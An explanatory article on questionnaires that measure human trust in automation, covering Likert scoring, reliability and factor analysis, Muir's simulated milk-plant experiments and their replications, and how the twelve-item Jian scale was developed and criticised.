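# Trust scales for human-machine interaction: the Lee and See framework and the questionnaires linked to it

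## What a trust questionnaire measures and how it is judged

A trust scale is a questionnaire that measures how far a person trusts a machine. The person uses an automated system, or watches or reads about one, and then rates a list of short statements such as "I am confident in the system". Researchers also study trust through interviews and open questions, but *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. The most popular questionnaire is the Jian scale, a list of twelve statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. John Lee and Katrina See published their framework four years later, and their definition of trust is now the most common one in research on AI.

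### Trust, belief and behaviour

In that definition, trust is the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Suppose a woman has to give a speech at her sister's wedding and asks a chatbot for a short poem to end it. She has seen the chatbot write good verse before, so she believes it is competent at this. That belief about the system's qualities is perceived trustworthiness, and it may be wrong. Her trust is the attitude that the poem will serve her at the wedding, although she cannot know how the guests will take it and will be embarrassed if they dislike it. Reliance is her act of reading the poem out as the chatbot wrote it.

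Each can occur without the others. With ten minutes to go, she may read out a poem she has doubts about. She may also trust the chatbot completely and still write her own poem because her sister would prefer it. Scharowski and colleagues therefore hold that a study that records only behaviour, such as how often people switch to an AI's recommendation, has not measured trust. They also note that a "trust" questionnaire made up of statements about a system's capability and benevolence measures perceived trustworthiness instead. The Jian scale mixes the two. "The system is reliable" expresses a belief about the system, while "I can trust the system" is closer to the attitude of trust.

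### From answers to a score

A Likert item is a statement with an ordered row of answers. It is named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who introduced the method in 1932 with five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) reserve the term "Likert scale" for a whole set of related items and call the row of answers the response format. They reviewed 110 papers from a human-robot interaction conference and found that 29% called a single item a scale. The difference matters because one answer contains a good deal of chance error, which tends to average out over several items, and one statement rarely covers every side of a complicated attitude. Schrum and colleagues recommend at least four items for something like trust.

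The Jian scale has twelve statements, each answered from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires about robots and automation, lists them all in its entry *Trust in Automation*. Five of the statements are negative, so a high answer to them means less trust. Researchers can reverse code these answers by subtracting them from 8 before averaging. Suppose the woman with the poem gives 5 to "I am confident in the system", 6 to "The system is dependable", 3 to "I am wary of the system" and 2 to "The system is deceptive". Reverse coding changes the 3 to a 5 and the 2 to a 6, so her composite score, the average of the four answers, is 5.5. Without reverse coding, her score would be 4.0, the middle of the scale, even though she is fairly trusting.

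Designers include negative statements because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Schrum and colleagues describe a study in which 60% of respondents agreed with a statement and 60% also agreed with its opposite. But negative statements confuse some respondents, and they are seldom true opposites of the positive ones (a chatbot that is not deceptive need not be dependable). Schrum and colleagues found the literature too divided to recommend either including or omitting negative statements.

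Averaging also assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. The answers are ordinal, so a 6 is more than a 5, but the step from 5 to 6 may not be as large as the step from 6 to 7. For example, if everyone in group A answers 5 to an item, while half of group B answer 2 and half answer 7, group B's average is 4.5 and group A appears more trusting. But if the step from 6 to 7 were worth three ordinary steps, a 7 should count as 9. Group B's average would then be 5.5, and group B would appear more trusting. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) reports that Liddell and Kruschke demonstrated this kind of reversal for single items, along with false positives and missed effects.

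Researchers largely agree that single items should not be analyzed with statistics that assume equal steps between answers, according to *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026). They disagree about scores that combine several items. Defenders of averaging say the usual tests are robust enough for these scores. Critics, including Liddell and Kruschke, answer that averaging ordinal numbers cannot create equal intervals. The alternative is a model that places each person's unobserved attitude on a continuous scale, which thresholds divide into the available answers. Seven answers need six thresholds, and the researcher estimates their spacing from the data instead of assuming it. Most trust researchers still average. A two-point difference between a system that works and one that fails is unlikely to depend on the spacing of the answers, but a difference of a fifth of a point might.

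The number of answer options affects how consistent the scores are. Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, gave 3,434 Taiwanese pupils a career-interest test in formats that ranged from five options to a continuous line. Reliability, on a measure where 1 is perfect, rose quickly up to a point between seven and eight options and much more slowly after that. For one of the six interests, it was 0.63 with five options, 0.73 with seven and 0.84 with the continuous line. In their simulations, the format mattered less for longer tests. Seven options therefore look like a sensible compromise, although Boateng, Neilands and colleagues (2018), in *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, recommend five when the options run from none of a quality to a lot of it, as they do on the Jian scale.

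### Reliability and Cronbach's alpha

Classical test theory treats every observed questionnaire score as a true score plus an error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people. One way to estimate it is to give the same people the questionnaire twice and correlate the results. This is difficult with trust because a week of using a machine may change how far a person trusts it, and a low correlation would then be weak evidence that the questionnaire is unreliable.

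Most researchers instead estimate reliability from a single sitting, by looking at how strongly the items correlate with one another. Their usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. Alkhadim (2022), in *Cronbach’s Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, gives its standardised form:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of items and r is their mean correlation. With r = 0.5, twelve items give an alpha of 6/6.5, or 0.92, and three items give 1.5/2, or 0.75. The longer questionnaire has a higher alpha only because it has more items, so anyone comparing the alpha of a short trust scale with that of a long one has to allow for the difference in length.

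Researchers commonly accept an alpha of 0.70, and Boateng and colleagues prefer a range of 0.80 to 0.95. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a 2023 review of clinical questionnaires, advises suspicion of values above 0.90, because designers can reach them by asking nearly the same thing several times. Alkhadim illustrated the problem with three statements about wanting to do better than other students. Their alpha fell from 0.90 to 0.79 after a correction for the overlap in their wording. That analysis used answers from only 37 students and a computer's estimate of how similar the sentences were, so the size of the drop is tentative. Similar wording may also inflate the alpha of the Jian scale, which includes both "The system is dependable" and "The system is reliable".

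A high alpha also doesn't prove that a questionnaire measures one thing. Suppose a questionnaire has two blocks of six items, and every pair of items correlates at 0.7 within a block and at zero between blocks. Of the 66 possible pairs, 30 lie within a block, so the mean correlation is 30 × 0.7 / 66, or about 0.32. The formula then gives an alpha of 0.85. Most journals would accept that figure without comment, even though the average of the twelve answers would combine two unrelated quantities.

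### Factor analysis

Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many things a set of items measures. A factor is an unobserved quantity inferred from items whose answers vary together, and an item's loading is how strongly it is tied to that factor. If the items share a single factor, an item's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two items should equal the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56. The square of the loading is the share of the item's variation that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.30 means 9%, which Boateng and colleagues consider inadequate. They report a common recommendation to keep items that load at 0.40 or above.

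In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher uses the data to find which items belong together, without specifying the groups in advance. The data also guide the choice of how many factors to keep, for example through a plot of how much each additional factor explains. With the two blocks above, the analysis would produce two factors of six items each. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher assigns each item to a factor in advance, usually sets its loadings on all other factors to zero, and checks how well the resulting model reproduces the correlations in the data, ideally with a new group of respondents. In large samples, the chi-square test of exact fit rejects models over trivial discrepancies, so researchers rely on fit indices.

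| Index | What it expresses | Usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| CFI (comparative fit index) | Improvement over a baseline model in which the items are unrelated | 0.95 or higher |
| RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) | Estimated misfit per degree of freedom, which takes the model's complexity into account | 0.06 or lower |
| SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) | Typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model implies | 0.08 or lower |

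These cut-offs are conventions that go back to the statisticians Hu and Bentler. For RMSEA, other authorities call values between 0.05 and 0.08 fair and only those above 0.10 poor. A model can also pass on one index and fail on another. The indices do reveal problems that alpha misses. A one-factor model of the two unrelated blocks can reproduce the correlations in one block but leaves those in the other unexplained, so its SRMR is about 0.3, nearly four times the limit. The indices cannot show why certain items go together. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that negatively worded items may form a separate factor merely because people misread or skip over the negative wording.

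Loadings also allow a better estimate of reliability. According to *Cronbach’s alpha in mathematics education research* (Zakariya, 2022), alpha equals reliability only if the items measure a single construct, load on it equally, and have uncorrelated errors. If only the equal-loadings condition fails, alpha is too low. If errors correlate, it can be too high, and Zakariya warns of an alpha of 0.75 where the true reliability is 0.60. When loadings differ, *Thinking thrice about sum scores* (2022) recommends coefficient omega, which is the squared sum of the loadings divided by that same quantity plus the summed error variances of the items. Three items with loadings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 have an omega of 0.75 and an alpha of 0.73. *Measures of public attitudes towards science*, a 2026 review, found that alpha was still the most common reliability statistic in its field.

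### Validity

Validity is the extent to which a questionnaire measures what its designers built it to measure. A questionnaire can be consistent without being valid. Twelve statements about the chatbot's pleasant tone, for example, would probably have an excellent alpha but reveal little about trust. The first item on the checklist that the HRI Scale Database applies to every scale is therefore whether the designers defined their construct, the thing they set out to measure. Construct validity is the broad question of whether scores behave as they should under that definition, and researchers answer it partly with factor analysis.

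Other evidence comes from comparing the scores with something outside the questionnaire. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) tests the Jian scale this way. In its first study, 270 Americans each read a description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that performed either well or badly. Scores were much higher for the systems that performed well, by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations. Boateng and colleagues would classify this comparison of known groups as evidence of construct validity, but Scharowski and colleagues call a very similar test criterion validity, so the label matters less than what was compared.

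A trust scale has convergent validity if its scores correlate with measures of things that theory links to trust. The researchers expected scores to correlate with people's propensity to trust, meaning their general readiness to trust before they encounter a particular system. They found a correlation with readiness to trust machines among readers of the favourable descriptions, but none with readiness to trust other people. It is unclear whether the missing correlation reflects a weakness in the scale or a mistaken expectation. Discriminant validity requires that scores not correlate too highly with measures of something different, such as a good mood.

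Criterion validity is how well scores relate to an outcome that matters in its own right. In the same study, trust scores predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendation, even after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education, propensity to trust and the quality of the system. But these intentions were also seven-point ratings from the same sitting, which may explain part of the agreement. Observing whether people follow the system's advice is a harder test.

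## 1983–1996: from trust between people to ratings of machines

According to Lee and See, Thomas Sheridan argued in 1975 that trust might shape how people deal with automation, just as it shapes how they deal with one another. Sheridan studied supervisory control, in which a person starts, watches and adjusts a process that otherwise runs automatically. The supervisor has to decide when to leave the machine alone and when to take over, and trust seemed likely to affect that decision. To test this idea, researchers needed a way to ask operators about trust and an account of what it consists of, which they borrowed from research on people.

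### Two accounts of trust between people

In 1983, the sociologist Bernard Barber described trust as a set of three expectations, which Jieun Lee (2020) explains in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. The most general is persistence, the expectation that the natural and moral order will continue, so that dropped objects will still fall tomorrow and most people will still behave decently. Technical competence is the expectation that someone will perform a role well, as a patient expects of a surgeon. Fiduciary responsibility is the expectation that someone with power over another person's affairs will put that person's interests first. A patient may have one of these last two expectations without the other, for example by believing that a surgeon operates well but recommends too many operations for the fee.

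Barber's account doesn't explain how trust grows between two particular people. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), in *Trust in close relationships*, offered a model of that, which they tested on established couples. It has three parts:

- Predictability concerns a partner's acts. If a man's partner has telephoned every evening for a month, he can predict tomorrow's call.
- Dependability concerns the partner's character. Once she has kept several promises that cost her something, he may conclude that she is a dependable person, which is a judgment about her and no longer about any one act.
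- Faith goes beyond the evidence. He may feel sure that she would care for him through a long illness, although nothing in their life together has tested this.

The three were expected to develop in that order, since each requires more experience with the partner than the one before and a larger inference from the partner's past behavior. In the couples' answers, faith was the most closely related to love and happiness.

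The researchers' 1985 questionnaire measured each part of trust with several statements. The University of Salford's *Trust Scale* entry describes it as 17 items scored from −3 to 3. A 1986 version by Rempel and Holmes, in *Trust Scale*, has 18 items on a seven-point scale, six for each part. Half of the items for each part are negative and need reverse coding. One predictability item is "My partner behaves in a consistent manner", and one faith item is about feeling secure in new situations because the partner will never let the respondent down.

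The order that engineers adopted was a hypothesis, and the evidence for it was weak from the start. Forty years later, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel calls the 1985 study "seriously under-powered" and its results preliminary. A survey of established couples also can't show which kind of trust came first. After the 1985 study, Rempel followed couples for two years and found that trust and generous readings of a partner's motives reinforced each other, but notes that research on how trust develops is still scarce.

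A third account came from Shoshana Zuboff, who observed workers in mills and offices as computers took over tasks they had done by hand and eye. In her account, published in 1988, their trust in the new technology depended on trial and error, an understanding of how it worked, and a leap of faith. Lee and See note that some paper mill operators rejected the automated controllers, so the mills risked losing their benefits. Trial and error resembles predictability in the couples' questionnaire, and the leap of faith resembles its faith component. Understanding has no obvious match there, but it matters with machines because an operator can study how they work. It fits more clearly into the later division of trust into performance, process and purpose.

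### Muir's table and the rating questions

Bonnie Muir, a researcher at the University of Toronto, combined Barber's account with that of Rempel and colleagues in papers of 1987 and 1994. Muir made Barber's expectations the rows of a table and the three stages of trust its columns. Persistence takes up three rows (physical, biological and moral), so the full table has fifteen cells. A shortened version, reworded for a machine, looks like this:

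| Expectation | Predictability of acts | Dependability of character | Faith in the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Physical events have followed natural laws | Nature is lawful | The laws will not change |
| Technical competence | The machine has done its job consistently | It is a dependable machine | It will remain dependable |
| Fiduciary responsibility | The machine has acted responsibly each time | It is a responsible machine | It will remain responsible |

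An operator who asks a pump for 20 litres a second illustrates the middle row. In the first cell, she can predict what the pump will do on the next request if it has delivered about 20 litres on every request this morning. In the second, she draws a conclusion about the pump as a whole, so she would also expect it to deliver 30 litres if asked. The third covers conditions for which she has no evidence, such as a surge of milk larger than any the pump has yet handled.

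The bottom row, responsibility, is harder to apply to a machine, because a pump has no interests that it could put first, as a surgeon might put a fee before a patient's health. Muir's question about responsibility was therefore whether the pump did the task it was designed for and kept up the volume of the system. Faith changed in a similar way, from confidence that a partner would go on caring, in the couples' questionnaire, to an expectation that the pump would cope with new conditions. Little of the moral content remained, and the items mostly measured competence under several names. This may be consistent with Rempel's account, in which any measure of confidence in an expected outcome measures trust, and the content of the items can vary with the subject.

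Muir turned the table into questions for operators to answer about each part of a simulated plant. Jieun Lee lists the questions about the pump, nearly all of which begin "To what extent":

| Quality | What the operator rated |
|---|---|
| Overall trust | how far they trusted the pump |
| Predictability | whether its behaviour could be predicted from moment to moment |
| Dependability | whether they could count on it to do its job |
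| Faith | whether it would cope with other states of the system in future |
| Competence | whether it worked properly and produced the flow they requested |
| Responsibility | whether it did its designed task and maintained the system volume |
| Reliability over time | whether it responded alike to like circumstances at different times |

Two further questions covered trust in the accuracy of the pump's response and trust in its display. Operators answered by marking a 100-millimetre line, with "not at all" or "none at all" at the left end and "extremely high" at the right. The score was the distance in millimetres from the left end to the mark.

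Later researchers often see the questions in a different format. The supplement to *How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2020) reprints four of them (predictability, dependability, faith and overall trust) under Muir's name, with answers from 1 to 10 and "Completely" as the top label. If people used both formats in the same way, a mark at 72 on the original line would equal about 7.5 on the new scale, but the different top label makes that uncertain. Having fewer options probably matters less than the changed label, since Yang and colleagues found that reliability rose only slowly beyond eight options. Researchers comparing new scores with Muir's should still use the original line.

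Muir's questions were also much less thorough than the couples' questionnaire. A single question replaced its six statements about faith, with no negative wording and no other items to average out chance error. This weakness affects the later dispute about which quality comes first.

### Milk, pumps and faults

The plant was a computer simulation of milk pasteurisation. A pump sent raw milk from a main vat to a heater. In Jieun Lee's reprogrammed version, a three-way valve then sent milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius to the output vat, discarded hotter milk as burnt, and returned cooler milk to the main vat. The operator tried to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible. She controlled the heater by hand, but for the pump she could either type in target flow rates or switch to an automatic mode that matched the pump to the incoming milk. Researchers could collect a trust rating and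 a record of the operator's behaviour from the same run.

Muir carried out the experiments for a 1989 thesis, but they appeared in a journal only in 1996. Lee and Moray had already used Muir's questions in a study published in 1992, *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*.

In Lee and Moray's version, participants ran two pumps and a heater, setting each to manual or automatic control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. Trust rose steadily while the plant worked normally. When a fault appeared, trust fell sharply, then partly recovered as participants learned to work around the fault, even though it continued. A single rating taken just after the fault appeared would have shown much lower trust than one taken ten trials later.

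Lee and Moray used regression to identify what caused trust to change, then built a "trust transfer function", a time-series equation that describes how trust responds to events over successive trials instead of treating each rating as independent. They also suggested that operators choose between manual and automatic control by weighing their trust in the controller against their confidence in their own ability. John Lee returned to this idea in a 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, and again with Moray in 1994.

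Muir's own experiments varied the faults more systematically. The pump could follow commands exactly, with a constant error or with a variable error, and its display could be accurate or have either kind of error, which gave nine versions of the plant. In the later replication, a constant error meant a flow 10% above the request, while a variable error was random, with a standard deviation of 2% of the target. An operator can learn to correct the constant error but not the random one, even though the random error is usually smaller. For example, she can get 20 litres from a pump with the constant error by requesting 18.2.

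Muir and Moray (1996) found in *Trust in automation. Part II* that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance. According to Jieun Lee, trust tended to grow over repeated runs when the pump worked properly or had a constant error, but not when its error varied. Trust otherwise changed little with experience. The growth under constant error fits the idea that people can come to trust a machine with a known flaw.

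When operators lost trust in one function of a component, they also trusted another function of the same component less, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component or to other systems. A researcher who asks only about "the system" may therefore miss that people trust one part of it and not another.

Muir and Moray also found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. Operators used manual control when they distrusted the automatic control, and the more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. These results gave later researchers a reason to take trust ratings seriously, because the marks operators made on a line were related to how they used the controls.

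### Predictability first, or faith

Muir and Moray expected trust in a machine to develop in the same order as trust between partners, based first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. They tested this by checking which of these ratings best predicted operators' overall trust at different points in their experience. Lee, Yamani and Itoh (2018) point out in *Revisiting Trust in Machines* that the results suggested the opposite order, with faith the best predictor at first, then dependability, and finally predictability.

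A reasonable explanation is that a new operator has seen too little of the machine to judge its consistency, so any trust she has must come from general hopes about machines of that kind. Zuboff's leap of faith would then come at the start. Later researchers cited the finding widely, but for more than twenty years nobody repeated the experiment directly.

Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, finally did so with a rebuilt version of the plant. Jieun Lee's thesis gives the fullest account. Twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan took part, more than in the original study. They trained for at least eight sessions, until they had scored above 80% on four runs in a row, and then completed four runs on each of the nine versions of the plant. Three students let the main vat run empty and crashed the plant, which left nine operators for the analysis.

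The regression results differed from Muir and Moray's. The R² values below are the share of the differences between operators in overall trust that each rating could account for on its own.

| Point in the experiment | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first use of the automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| First training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
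| Last run of the fault-free plant | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Dependability was the best predictor every time. The team also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two models account for the data. After the first use of the automatic pump, the ratings were 182 times as likely under a model with dependability as under a model with no predictor. For faith, the figure was only 1.9, which provides little evidence either way.

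The replication also differed from the original in other ways. Responsibility now predicted overall trust better than competence did in eight of the nine versions of the plant. Faults in the pump's control had no clear effect on overall trust, but a randomly wrong display lowered it to 75 points, from 83 with an accurate display. Trust grew over repeated runs when the pump was exact or had a variable error, whereas Muir and Moray had seen it grow when the error was constant. Trust again correlated positively with use of the automatic pump, but the correlation was 0.31, so trust accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in use.

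Long, Lee and colleagues then ran two more experiments with the simulated plant, reported in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (2022). The second used engineering students, as Muir and Moray had done. In both experiments, dependability was the best initial predictor of trust, but this time predictability and faith became important later. The replications found the same quality most important at first but differed on what became important afterwards. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II* entry, part of an online catalogue of replications, lists only the 2021 experiment and records its outcome as "failed".

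### What nine operators can settle

Estimates from nine people are very imprecise. After the first use of the automatic pump, faith had an R² of 0.45, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.67 with overall trust. The usual 95% interval around that correlation runs from 0.01 to 0.92. The true correlation could be almost zero or nearly as strong as that of dependability, whose interval runs from 0.77 to 0.99. The original study had fewer than twelve operators, so its ranking of the three qualities was similarly uncertain. The order could easily differ between two such studies even if nothing about people or machines had changed.

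The replication team checked its sample size in advance. Jieun Lee reports that ten operators would give a more than 80% chance of detecting the early association between faith and trust found in the original study. But a sample that small has that chance only if the true correlation is about 0.78 or higher. Small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they report as significant, so the association the team planned for may have been larger than the real one.

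The number of ratings can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The analysis of competence and responsibility pooled 324 sets of ratings, 36 from each of nine operators. One operator's answers resemble each other, since that person may mark everything high or everything low. The pooled regression treated them as 324 separate observations, which produces very small p-values but little evidence about how a tenth operator would respond. This may matter here because three of the operators used only manual control and three used only the automatic pump. Competence was the better predictor of trust in the manual group and responsibility in the automatic group, so the better predictor overall could depend on which kind of operator signed up.

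The questions also overlap. For a pump, performing "its function properly" is nearly the same as performing the task it was designed to do, and answers to the competence and responsibility questions correlated at 0.79 overall and at 0.97 in one version of the plant. The three stages of trust overlap too. Statisticians measure such overlap with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is here the share of the variance in one predictor that the other predictors account for. At the limit of 10, the others account for 90% of it. The factors for predictability and dependability exceeded that limit at two of the four points in the table above.

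The replication team, like Muir and Moray, used stepwise regression, which first selects the rating that best predicts trust and adds another only if it improves the prediction enough. When two ratings are almost interchangeable, a difference of a few millimetres in where one operator marks the line can change which rating is selected. Jieun Lee therefore ran separate analyses at the two affected points. With dependability left out, predictability and faith together accounted for 84% of the differences in trust after the first training session. Dependability was the best single predictor, but the other two ratings contained much of the same information.

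The wording of the questions also favored dependability. Many people would treat "can you count on the pump to do its job?" and "do you trust the pump?" as the same question. The faith question asks for a forecast about conditions the operator hasn't seen, so people are likely to answer it less consistently. Even if faith and dependability contributed equally to trust, the dependability ratings would probably have matched the trust ratings more closely because the two questions are so close in meaning. Every replication that used the same questions would share this bias, so agreement between replications can't rule it out.

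A more basic problem is that the regressions show which rating best separates operators who trust the pump more from those who trust it less at a given moment, not how trust develops. If every operator's faith in the pump rose by 20 points between the first session and the last, that would be a large development, but every R² for faith would stay the same because the differences between operators wouldn't change. To find out whether one kind of trust grows into another, researchers would have to follow the changes within each person, preferably with several questions for each quality and many more people.

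The replications still count against the original finding. If faith dominated early trust by a wide margin, it should have been the best predictor in at least one of the three repeated experiments. A driving-simulator study in Jieun Lee's thesis also found that dependability shaped initial trust in a partly automated car. A further run of the milk plant experiment with Japanese engineering students produced mostly similar results, but faith was the best predictor when participants understood how all the subsystems worked. This exception is hard to reconcile with the explanation that people rely on faith because they lack knowledge. However, the studies share researchers and methods, so they are not fully independent.

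The reasons the results changed are less clear. Jieun Lee suggests that people have become used to automation since the 1980s, noting that the new operators ran the pump automatically 63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67% in the original. Low confidence in manual control could also explain the difference, since participants found the task hard and expected the automatic mode to score better. Culture may also have contributed. The simulations differed too. The rebuilt plant had a default flow of 20 litres a second, while a display in the original paper shows 80. A 10% error is 2 litres a second at the rebuilt plant's flow and 8 at the flow shown in the original, and the new operators had trouble telling the faults apart.

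Professional operators may differ from both groups of students. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied trust in a working rail automation system and found that understanding mattered most, with predictability also important, as Muir had originally expected. Jieun Lee attributes the contrast partly to risk. The students knew that no real milk would spoil and that a poor score would have no consequences for them, whereas rail staff can't ignore even small errors. Lee and See later defined trust as requiring vulnerability, and the simulated plant involved very little.

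## 2000: one questionnaire built from words, one from theory

Muir's questions came from theories of trust between people, and nobody had checked whether the people who answered them thought about machines in those terms. Two questionnaires published in 2000 addressed this. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury, at the State University of New York at Buffalo, collected everyday words about trust and used people's ratings to choose which ones to include in their questionnaire. Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor, in Australia, asked computer users what trust in a computer involves and compared the answers with existing theories.

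### From 138 words to twelve statements

In an earlier report on the same work for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) objected that every existing questionnaire reflected its designer's theory. Designers had also assumed that distrust is the opposite of trust and that trust in machines resembles trust in people, but neither assumption was certain. Drury had helped to show in 1996 that comfort and discomfort in a chair involve different factors, and the same might be true of trust and distrust.

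The team began with 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of English or linguistics marked each word as positively related to trust, negatively related or unrelated. They also wrote descriptions of trust and distrust, which supplied 38 more words. The team removed most words that at least four of the seven considered unrelated to trust in every context. It also removed words such as "assertion" that some students linked to trust and others to distrust. It kept words from earlier trust questionnaires even if the students thought them irrelevant, so "familiarity" stayed on the list. This left 96 words, although the reported additions and deletions would leave 116.

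Next, 120 students rated how closely the remaining words were related to trust or distrust, on a seven-point scale from negatively to positively related. Each student rated the words for only one of six concepts: trust or distrust in people, in automated systems or in general. For each of the three contexts, the team took the ten words most positively related to trust and the ten most negatively related. Because the lists overlapped, only 30 different words remained, 15 positive and 15 negative.

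The five words closest to trust in automated systems were "trustworthy", "loyalty", "reliability", "honor" and "familiarity". The first three were also in the top five for trust between people. Loyalty is an odd quality to expect of a machine, but the raters were not asked about a particular machine, and some may have rated the words for trust in general.

Another 30 participants, ten for each context, then rated the similarity of every possible pair of the 30 words, from "Totally different" to "Almost the same". The 435 comparisons took each person one to two hours. To check that ten people were enough, the team measured how much the average ratings changed as each person was added. For automated systems, the total squared change fell from 450 with the second person to 3.2 with the tenth. Most of that fall was to be expected, because the tenth person has only a tenth of the weight in the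 average. The figure would shrink about 45-fold even if people disagreed just as much throughout. Ten other students might have produced somewhat different results.

The team used cluster analysis to group the words. The procedure starts with each word on its own, joins the two most similar, and continues joining words and groups until everything forms one tree. Cutting the tree near its root gives a few large groups, and cutting it further out gives many small ones. No rule dictates where to cut. Jian and colleagues had already run a factor analysis on the earlier ratings, which was hard to interpret but suggested 11 to 13 groups, so they chose a cut that gave a similar number. They then wrote one statement for each of the twelve clusters. These are five of them:

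| Words in the cluster | Statement |
|---|---|
| Deception, lie, falsity, betray, misleading, phony, cheat | "The system is deceptive" |
| Sneaky, steal | "The system behaves in an underhanded manner" |
| Fidelity, loyalty | "The system is dependable" |
| Honesty, promise, reliability, trustworthy, friendship, love | "The system is reliable" |
| Entrust | "I can trust the system" |

The other negative statements concern suspicion, wariness and harmful outcomes, and the other positive ones concern confidence, security, integrity and familiarity. On the original form, respondents mark each answer with an X on a seven-point line.

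The statement about suspicion is awkward to answer because it covers the system's intent, actions and outputs together, and a person may suspect a chatbot's output without suspecting any intent behind it. Familiarity is a doubtful sign of trust. Someone who has used a bad printer for ten years could answer 7 on the familiarity statement, which would raise her trust score.

### Trust and distrust on one line

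Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension, so the questionnaire can give a single trust score. Their evidence was the correlation between ratings of trust and distrust, which was −0.95 for automated systems, −0.95 for people and −0.96 for trust in general. They calculated that any other factor could explain at most 10% of the variation in the trust ratings.

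To calculate these correlations, the team averaged each word's trust ratings from one group of students and its distrust ratings from a different group, then correlated the two sets of averages across words. "Honesty", for example, would have a high average for trust and a low one for distrust. No student rated both trust and distrust, and none rated an actual system. The result shows that English speakers treat "trust" and "distrust" as opposites in meaning, but it can't show that people who trust a particular machine also feel little distrust of it.

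The two questions can have different answers. Suppose half of a chatbot's users rely on it every day and have often caught it inventing facts. They average 6 on the trust statements and 5 on the distrust statements. The other half have hardly used it and average 3 and 2. Across these users, trust and distrust rise together, even though all of them would agree that "honest" is the opposite of "deceptive". Researchers need the same people to rate a system on both sets of statements to find out which pattern holds. Studies that did this, from 2008 onward, tended to find two factors.

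Averaging over a group also strengthens the correlation, because it largely cancels out the disagreements individual students will have had about many of the words. Removing ambiguous words in the first stage probably helped too.

The ratings differed between people and machines in one way. A word that scored 2 points above neutral for trust in machines had an expected distrust score about 2 points below neutral. For trust between people, the expected distrust score was only about 1.6 points below. Jian and colleagues suggest that people find it unpleasant to judge others as untrustworthy and are more comfortable describing degrees of trust. If so, a single line from distrust to trust may describe trust in machines slightly better than trust between people.

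### The case against the method, and for it

Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database found that the Jian scale met only six of their 13 guidelines. Their most basic complaint is that the paper doesn't define trust. Without a definition, nobody can check whether the twelve statements cover what the designers meant to measure or whether some, such as the one about familiarity, don't belong.

The reviewers also point out that participants judged words, while the questionnaire consists of statements. Jian and colleagues list the words behind each statement but don't explain how they chose its wording. This gap matters most for the statements about dependability and reliability. The participants placed "loyalty" and "honesty" in different clusters, but the team turned the first cluster into "dependable" and the second into "reliable", which are nearly synonyms. Another team could have used the same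 clusters to write "The system is loyal to its users" and "The system is honest". The near-duplicate statements that may inflate the scale's alpha therefore came from the team's wording, not from the participants' ratings.

Another complaint is that the clusters the statements were based on seem to match the tree for trust between people, not the one for trust in machines. But the captions of the two trees were probably swapped. Jian and colleagues write that "fidelity" stood alone in trust between people and was paired with "loyalty" for machines, while the labelled trees show the reverse. If the captions were swapped, the team used the right clusters.

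The paper included no test of reliability or validity for the finished statements. The designers acknowledged this, calling the scale "proposed" and describing the experiment it needed, in which a system gets worse and researchers check whether people both use it less and rate it lower. The scale's later popularity is little evidence that the original study justified it.

The method still had advantages over what came before. Muir's questions could show which of the qualities in her table predicted trust, but not whether the table accurately described how people think. Jian and colleagues gave participants a chance to contradict them. They might have found that people use different words for trust in machines than for trust in people, or that some words apply only to distrust. The scale is also useful for comparing theories because it wasn't built from one, so its statements don't assume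 that trust develops in particular stages.

In *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a guide to measuring trust in air traffic control, Goillau, Kelly and colleagues (2003) credit the Buffalo team with the first empirical evidence that one scale can cover both trust and distrust. This credit is fair as long as the evidence is about what the words mean.

The evidence that trust in machines resembles trust in people is weaker than the reported correlations suggest. Jian and colleagues compared the order of the 30 words in the three trees and found rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But all three trees list the 15 negative words before the 15 positive ones, which alone would produce a correlation of about 0.75 even if the order within each half were random. The overlap between the lists of top words is better evidence, although it may partly reflect that participants had no real machine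 to think about.

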